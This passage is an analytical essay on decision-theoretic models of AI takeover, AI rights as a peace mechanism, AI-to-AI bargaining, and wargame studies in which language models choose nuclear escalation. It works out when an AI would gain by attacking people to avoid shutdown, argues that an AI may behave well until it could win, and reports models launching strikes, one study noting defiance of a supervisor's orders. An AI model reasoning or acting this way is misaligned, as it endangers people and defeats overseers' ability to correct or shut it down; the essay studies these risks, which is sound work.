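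AI systems currently own nothing, and in the simple model, an attacker that owns nothing prefers war to the status quo at any level of destruction below 100%. But a running AI could still lose its ability to pursue its goals, because people would probably shut it down if its attack failed.

### Saklakov's model of takeover

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI's choice between cooperating forever and taking over immediately. A cooperative AI earns a reward of 1 at each time step, but at every step people may shut it down permanently. An AI that takes over gives up the current step's reward and incurs a one-time penalty. It then earns 1 at every later step, with no risk of shutdown.

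Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI values a reward at the next step 99% as much as the same reward now. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperation is worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 steps of reward.

Takeover is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 steps of reward, minus the reward the AI gives up by attacking. The AI gains by attacking if it gives up less than about 49 steps of reward.

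Less patient systems would attack only at a much lower cost. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, takeover is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 3.7 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would not attack even at zero cost and with a 50% risk of shutdown per step.

Saklakov also claims that almost any AI with no built-in objection to harming people would have an incentive to take over. He relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that in many simple models, the best policy for most possible goals is to avoid shutdown. But an AI can prefer to avoid shutdown and still consider some losses too great to accept for it. By Saklakov's own threshold, a takeover isn't worth attempting if the AI's losses would be large enough.

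### If the takeover might fail

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. The arithmetic below extends his formulas to cases where it may fail, and the results are not his. Suppose takeover succeeds with probability p, and failure is worth nothing to the AI because people shut it down. The attack is then worth 99p minus the reward lost in carrying it out. Even if carrying it out loses no reward, the attack needs more than a 51% chance of success to be better than cooperation. If it loses 20 steps of reward whether or not it succeeds, it needs a 71% chance.

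The table holds the discount factor at 0.99 and varies the risk of shutdown. Saklakov calculated the value of cooperation and the highest worthwhile cost for a 1% risk, and the other figures extend those calculations.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which certain takeover pays | Success chance needed if the attack is free | Success chance needed if it costs 20 |
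|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% | 29% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% | Never worthwhile |
| None | 100 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step lowers the highest cost at which an attack is still worthwhile for the AI from 49 steps to 8. An AI that expects to keep running has little to gain from a risky attack. But people who rarely shut systems down may also leave a dangerous one running. Over 100 steps, the chance that they shut the AI down falls from 63% to about 10%.

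In the model, the risk of shutdown is the same however the AI behaves, so the real choice may be less harsh than the model implies. People could promise to shut down only systems that misbehave. But they would have to be able to tell which systems those are, and an AI that planned to attack later would have good reason to behave well now.

Fear could make an attack more attractive to an AI. If frightened people raised the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10%, an AI that would lose nothing by attacking would need only a 9% chance of success to make an attack worthwhile. Saklakov argues that no peace with such an AI can be stable, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. He assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. In practice people would have to estimate the AI's, and Saklakov thinks checking them exactly could require more computation than anyone could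 carry out.

Saklakov's model may understate the appeal of attack because it gives the AI the same reward per step before and after a takeover, although control of the world's resources could help it achieve far more. If the reward doubled after a takeover, an attack that cost the AI nothing would need only about a 25% chance of success to be worthwhile at a 1% risk of shutdown.

He also leaves out the possibility that the AI grows stronger while it waits. Suppose the fighting itself would cause the AI no losses, and an attack has a 40% chance of success now but would have a 90% chance in ten steps. Attacking now is worth about 40, and cooperating for ever is worth 50. Cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82, even allowing for the chance that people shut the AI down in the meantime. Good behaviour by an AI that would lose a war today is therefore weak evidence that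 it will behave well once it could win.

### An AI whose goals rule out attack

The discussion so far concerns an AI that doesn't mind harming people. Saklakov models an aligned AI, one whose goals fit human interests, as incurring an enormous penalty if it attacks. He proves that such an AI would never attack, however likely people were to shut it down. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, but it shows that an AI with suitable goals would be peaceful even if war did little damage and victory were certain.

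A large penalty might not deter an AI from attacking. At a 1% risk of shutdown, a penalty of 60 steps of reward would deter an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, but one with a discount factor of 0.999 would attack despite any penalty below about 908 steps. Developers who relied on a fixed penalty would need to know how much the AI valued the distant future. A goal that ruled out attack regardless of the gain would avoid this problem, provided the AI also counted a quiet seizure of power as an attack.

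For an AI that cares about people, human deaths are a reason not to go to war. People might still distrust such an AI and shut it down unnecessarily. Saklakov describes this as a route to conflict, but in his model an aligned AI accepts being shut down, so people would lose a useful system without having to fight a war.

### Would rights give AI a reason to keep the peace?

Nobody yet knows how to give AI systems such goals reliably. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) therefore ask what could keep the peace with an AI whose goals conflict with people's. They argue that current law encourages conflict because it treats AI systems as property. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the first. The owner gets the benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone.

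In the game, humans and AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Either side would want the effects of its attack to be permanent, since a weakened opponent might recover and strike back. The table shows what each side gets.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
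| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an attacker it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred the 3,000 they would get from peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

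The result depends on how destructive an attack is. In these figures, an unanswered attack destroys only a sixth of the total that peace would produce. If it destroyed more than half, attacking a peaceful opponent would leave the attacker worse off than peace, and the strong claim would be true of both sides. If the attacker ended up with 2,500, for example, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone, but would still attack if it thought the other was more than one-third likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

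Legal threats would not help, they argue, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down would be better for the AI, but people would lose about as much as the AI gained. People might therefore take the right away later, and the AI would know that.

One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. A court could not enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue. But it could enforce billions of small trades, and an attack would end the profits from all of them.

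In the table's terms, trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side for them to do better by leaving a peaceful partner alone than by attacking it. At a 5% discount rate, profits of just over 100 a year forever would be enough. These figures are calculated from the table, not taken from Salib and Goldstein's own trade model. Even with that much trade, a side that expected the other to attack would still do better to attack than to do nothing.

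Ownership would also make an AI easier to deter, because fines could hurt it and war would put its property at risk. In the bargaining model, an AI with a 70% chance of victory that holds 10 of 100 units prefers war to the status quo unless war destroys more than 86% of the total. If it held 35 units, the threshold would fall to 50%. But property would also give the AI more to fight with. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, because the same rights make peace more profitable. That is plausible while trade with people remains valuable, but if trade later lost its value, the AI would still have the power it had gained from its property.

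They expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do simpler work, so it could spend its time on something more profitable. Economists call this comparative advantage.

An AI can gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it might gain even more by conquering them. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 a year to an AI, but the land and energy that support that person would be worth 15 to it. The AI would gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading. Trade protects people from a rational attacker only if the profits from trade plus the attacker's losses in a war would exceed what the attacker could seize.

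Courts are another weak point because they can enforce contracts only while the state is stronger than the parties. Once an AI could defeat the police and the army, it would keep its contracts only if it found them useful, so people could not be sure that it would keep them. Salib and Goldstein mostly limit their argument to systems of moderate power, which can't be confident of beating humanity. The proposal is reasonable within that range, but it does not solve the commitment problem if AI keeps getting stronger.

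Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a thousand copies of one AI counted as one owner or a thousand. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate, but copies given different work might develop different goals. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, covers both this problem and whether companies could profitably build AI systems with rights. A company might have little reason to spend billions of dollars on a system that could keep its own earnings.

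The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses going further by giving AI systems the independence they ask for and many of the rights of adult humans. It acknowledges that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

### Could AI systems settle their own disputes without war?

AI systems might also fight each other, perhaps on behalf of rival companies or governments. They could bind themselves to agreements in ways people can't. One AI might let another inspect its program, or both might hand control of the disputed resources to a third system they had built together. If such commitments were reliable, they would remove the main obstacle to peace between states that distrust each other.

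Inspection may be difficult. An AI that could read every number inside a rival might still be unable to predict what the rival would do, just as developers often can't predict what their own systems will do. It could run a copy of the rival through thousands of tests, but the copy might recognise the tests and behave differently. It would also have to rule out hidden copies elsewhere that hadn't made the same promises as the rival.

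Two AIs that disagreed about who would win a war could agree to simulate it instead of fighting. Suppose they dispute 100 units, and simulations give one side a 70% chance of winning. If they ran a single simulated war and the winner took all 100 units, the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement, because even the weaker side could expect to get something from a real war.

Dividing the resources 70 to 30, to match the simulated odds, would be safer, and both sides would prefer it to fighting. The simulation would only have to settle the odds.

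To simulate a war accurately, both AIs would have to reveal their real weapons and plans, which Japan could not safely do in 1904. A sealed computer could take in both sides' secrets and report only the odds, but each AI could still feed it false information to get a larger share of a settlement. Hidden information serious enough to cause a war might therefore also prevent an accurate simulation of it.

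Reliable commitments can also cause conflicts. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units. One binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 70, its share according to military strength, and the other binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 50, an equal share. These demands add up to 120, so the AIs go to war even though both know the odds and believe each other's commitments.

They could avoid this by making their commitments conditional, for example by agreeing to accept any division produced by a shared procedure. They would still have to choose the procedure, and each would prefer one that favoured its own side. An AI might also rush to commit first to force its rival to give way. If both rushed, they could lock in incompatible demands before either learned what the other had done.

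The penalty for disagreement can be smaller than a full war. If the stronger AI insisted on 70 units, the other could take the remaining 30 and destroy 20 of its rival's. The stronger AI would end up with 50, no more than an equal division would have given it. This works only if the stronger AI doesn't retaliate.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested another way of making failed bargaining less harmful. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves a local market. The owner could give their AI agent a surrogate goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, and make the agent care about this as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way.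 If the agent refused and the rival carried out the threat, the owner would not be harmed.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat, and checked whether agents based on language models responded to both in the same way. Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, as did using separate requests to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. The separate requests had the fewest side effects because they left the agent's behaviour unchanged when it detected no surrogate threat.

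These experiments show that developers can give an agent roughly the right responses in simple cases where it either gives in or refuses. They don't show that a rival would believe in the surrogate goal, and Oesterheld and colleagues say the method depends on that belief. The rival would also have no particular reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats would be equally burdensome for it and equally effective, so the owner might have to make its agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

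Even a successful bargain between AI systems might not protect people. Two AIs could avoid a war by dividing resources that people now own, and this would be an efficient settlement under the bargaining model, which includes only the parties that can fight. People's interests would affect the bargain only if people could still harm the AIs' interests, had something to offer them, or had built at least one AI that cared what happened to people.

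## What language models do when they must decide whether to attack

Theoretical models of AI attack must make assumptions about an AI's goals and how it weighs losses. Researchers can instead describe a crisis to a language model and see whether it attacks. If expected losses deter today's language models from starting a war, they should attack less often as those losses rise.

### How much do losses count?

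The experiment closest to this question is in Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025). He told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion. He used five scenarios, which resemble the wars in Iraq, Libya and Ukraine, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and an American defence of Taiwan. In each scenario he set seven facts to either a high or a low value and ran all 128 combinations 100 times, which gave him 64,000 answers in total.

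The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers scored above 50. The table shows how much each change affected the score.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Public support for war rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| Foreign condemnation goes from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| The invader's military deaths in the first month rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
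| Economic loss rises from 2% of output or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| The opportunity to attack will close soon instead of lasting a year | +1.1 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model responds to costs but gives them less weight than victory and public support. The model certainly responded to costs, since the four together lowered the score by about 29 points, more than a better chance of victory raised it. The claim about weight is harder to accept because the changes differ in size. The chance of victory rises by at least 40 percentage points, while the economic loss grows by as little as 3% of output.

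How a rational government would compare these changes depends on what victory is worth, which the scenarios don't state. If victory were worth a quarter of a year's output, a 40-point increase in the probability of winning would be worth 10% of a year's output, a little over three times the added economic loss. The model gave victory three and a half times as much weight as the economic loss, so its answers could reflect a sensible calculation.

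Economic loss also lowered the score by 9.7 points when victory was likely but by only 3.3 when it was unlikely. The bargaining model predicts a similar pattern when war destroys the prize, because the destruction matters more to a side that expects to win it. But the difference may have arisen only because scores were already low when victory was unlikely and had little room to fall.

Chupilkin repeated the Ukraine-like scenario with four other models. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o, which almost always declined to invade, to 39 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score fell by 17 points when its own side would suffer heavy military losses, but it fell by 8 when victory became more likely. In any ordinary weighing of costs and gains, a better chance of winning favors attacking, and Chupilkin suspects that the model struggled with the scenario.

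The wording may also have distorted the results. The printed question always asks whether to invade Country B, even in the scenario about defending a partner, where Country B is the partner. That scenario had the highest average score, 43.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models over whole crises instead of asking them a single question. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

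In 95% of the games, at least one side launched tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited attacks on military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, which is aimed at cities. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war.

The models often wrote about retaliation, but it seldom stopped them. In one game against a copy of itself, Claude noted that both sides had similar nuclear strength and that further escalation "risks catastrophic outcomes". It then ordered several nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would encourage rivals everywhere. Nuclear threats did not work well either. After a nuclear-level move the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and after actual nuclear use only 18%. (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)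 gives 25% as the response to nuclear use, but that figure also covers alerts and threats.)

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it used them in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. When a game would end after 12 to 20 turns and whoever held more territory would win, it used them every time and won three quarters of its games. It still tried to limit the damage. Near the end of one game, it ordered multiple tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets".

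Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. This matters because some scenarios gave the models strong reasons to attack. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of the nation and that all options must be considered. A model that attacked in these scenarios may have been responding to those statements rather than to the deadline.

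The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' armed forces, but the score left out dead civilians and ruined cities, so a nuclear victory counted as much as a conventional one.

No model used any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this alarming, and it suggests the models were reluctant to concede anything. But the rules included no binding settlement. A game could end with one side's victory or surrender, with both sides choosing strategic war, or at the turn limit. Neither player could offer a share of the territory in exchange for a lasting peace, so the games could not test whether models would find the bargain that the inefficiency result implies should usually exist.

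Another problem is that, to simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing each nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. These replacements caused two of the three strategic wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately. The forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals still count the accidents as the models' behaviour. This is a fair criticism of his charts, though he explains in the text which wars were accidental. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, described the paper as more careful than most of the headlines about it.

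In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) looked for the same escalation and at first did not find it. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but went several turns without starting a war. This surprised League and Dawson enough that they raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. A single peaceful game proves little, but it suggests that a game's design has a lot to do with how violent it becomes.

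### Fewer nuclear attacks in single decisions

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

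In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models chose threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%).

Part of the contrast with Payne's 95% arises because he counted games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's rules and prompts, and each side's reactions to the other, could explain much of the remaining difference.

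Pressure had a smaller effect in this study. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the share of nuclear threats and attacks by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country the models advised mattered more. Averaged over all models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since some countries openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

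The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. With DeepSeek, 42% of the prompts produced a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others, although only the order of the options had changed.

### An attack without retaliation

If a model holds back to avoid losses, removing the losses should make it attack. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) came close to testing this with nine models. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would eliminate Beta and win the game at once, with no retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of deaths or morality.

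Touchent varied how much of the resource each side already held and ran every version 30 times. The table gives the results in English for six of the models.

| Model | Launches when losing (10% to 55%) | Launches when level (30% each) | Launches when winning (55% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
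| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the most revealing because a nuclear launch did not help Alpha reach the goal set in the prompt. Under the rules, Alpha could protect its lead and win by choosing the strongest conventional action, which Beta could match but not beat. A model that put any value on the lives of Beta's people therefore had a reason not to launch, but GPT-5.2 launched every time. In one run in Japanese, it explained that there was "no modeled cost" (Touchent's translation), apparently considering only the downsides listed in the prompt.

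Some models' responses did include moral objections to attacking. When Claude Sonnet was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent notes that this doesn't prove the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasons and its decision together.

Sonnet's launch rate also depended on the language: switching to Japanese lowered it from 93% to 17% when the sides were level, and from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning. The number of people at risk is the same in both languages, so a model that weighed their lives consistently would decide the same way in each.

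Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and its rate of nuclear use varied too much between them for a single figure to describe how readily it attacks. It used nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and all of those with one, and in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's test.

### Earlier experiments and comparisons with people

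Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) ran the first of these simulations in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*. They had language models play the countries in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period, to learn what triggers wars and whether those wars were avoidable. Each country had a profile covering matters such as its leadership, armed forces and public morale. A model might go to war in such a game because its training data included accounts of what happened in 1914.

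In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in a new wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that violent actions were still less common than peaceful ones. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

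Later researchers also worried about escalation but used different methods. Chupilkin changed one fact at a time, Payne let models build reputations over many turns, and Jensen and colleagues repeated every question to see whether the answer was stable.

Fewer studies compare models with people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario, which is closer to the study's own wording.

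NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame at George Mason University in which human players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia during a crisis in the Arctic. The AI kept up effective pressure on them throughout. Because the two sides had different roles, the game can't show whether people playing Russia would have attacked more or less often than the AI did.

People can also be willing to use nuclear weapons in hypothetical scenarios. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most of the Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Like the models, they faced no consequences for their answers. A high launch rate in a hypothetical crisis is therefore weak evidence that models are more warlike than people.

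### What a simulated crisis can show

A language model loses nothing when it starts a nuclear war in a game, and it is playing a national leader or adviser whose goals the researcher has chosen. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would fight people for its own goals, or how much weight it would give to losing the data centres it ran on.

The models may also be imitating what they have read. Their training data includes thrillers, histories and Cold War strategy, much of which discusses tactical nuclear weapons as something a commander might use. Payne answers that his three models behaved very differently in the same setting, so its resemblance to the Cold War can't have determined their choices. His argument is reasonable, but different models can imitate different parts of what they have read. Claude, for example, justified one nuclear threat by citing its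 assigned role as aggressor and the prompt's warning that the opportunity might not come again.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. It is hard to know how this would affect the results, since a model might act more peacefully in a test because its answers may be checked, or attack more freely because nobody will die. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

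The experiments are better evidence about the advice an official might get from such a system. A planner who asked DeepSeek the same question twice could get a nuclear threat first and a conventional one second. One who told GPT-5.2 to win and did not mention the enemy's civilians might get a plan that ignored them. The advice would affect a decision only if officials accepted it, and a military system with its own instructions and documents might answer differently.

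### Testing the calculation directly

None of these experiments raises the destructiveness of war in steps while keeping everything else fixed. Chupilkin used only two levels for each cost, and Payne's scoring left out most of the destruction. A better test would use the bargaining model's numbers. The prompt would state that two countries dispute resources worth 100, give the attacker's share and its chance of victory, and say how much of the total a war would destroy. The language model would choose between attacking and keeping what it has, as the destruction rose from zero to 90%.

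A model that maximises its expected share should stop attacking at these levels:

| Attacker's current share | Stops attacking with a 70% chance of victory | Stops attacking when victory is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 86% destruction | Above 90% |
| 35 | Above 50% | Above 65% |
| 50 | Above 29% | Above 50% |

If a model's attacks dropped off near these levels of destruction, and the drop-off point shifted when its share changed, that would be good evidence that it was weighing the destruction. A risk-averse model would stop attacking at a lower level when victory was uncertain, but it should still tolerate more destruction when it held less. A model that refused at every level would be following a rule against attacking. It would be ignoring the destruction if it attacked at every level. The column for certain victory tests the strong claim that destruction can make peace rational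 even for the winner.

Researchers could then offer the attacker a settlement. With a 70% chance of victory and 20% destruction, it should accept any share above 56%. They could also use the same numbers in a dispute between two companies, to see whether the model was responding to the arithmetic or to the word "war". Adding deaths on the other side would test whether the model counted losses that did not reduce its own share.

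Running each of the six cases in the table 100 times at each of ten levels of destruction would take 6,000 answers per model, about an eighth of the number Jensen and colleagues collected from each of theirs. A model that passed would not necessarily be safe, since the same calculation would favor attacking whenever war would destroy little enough.
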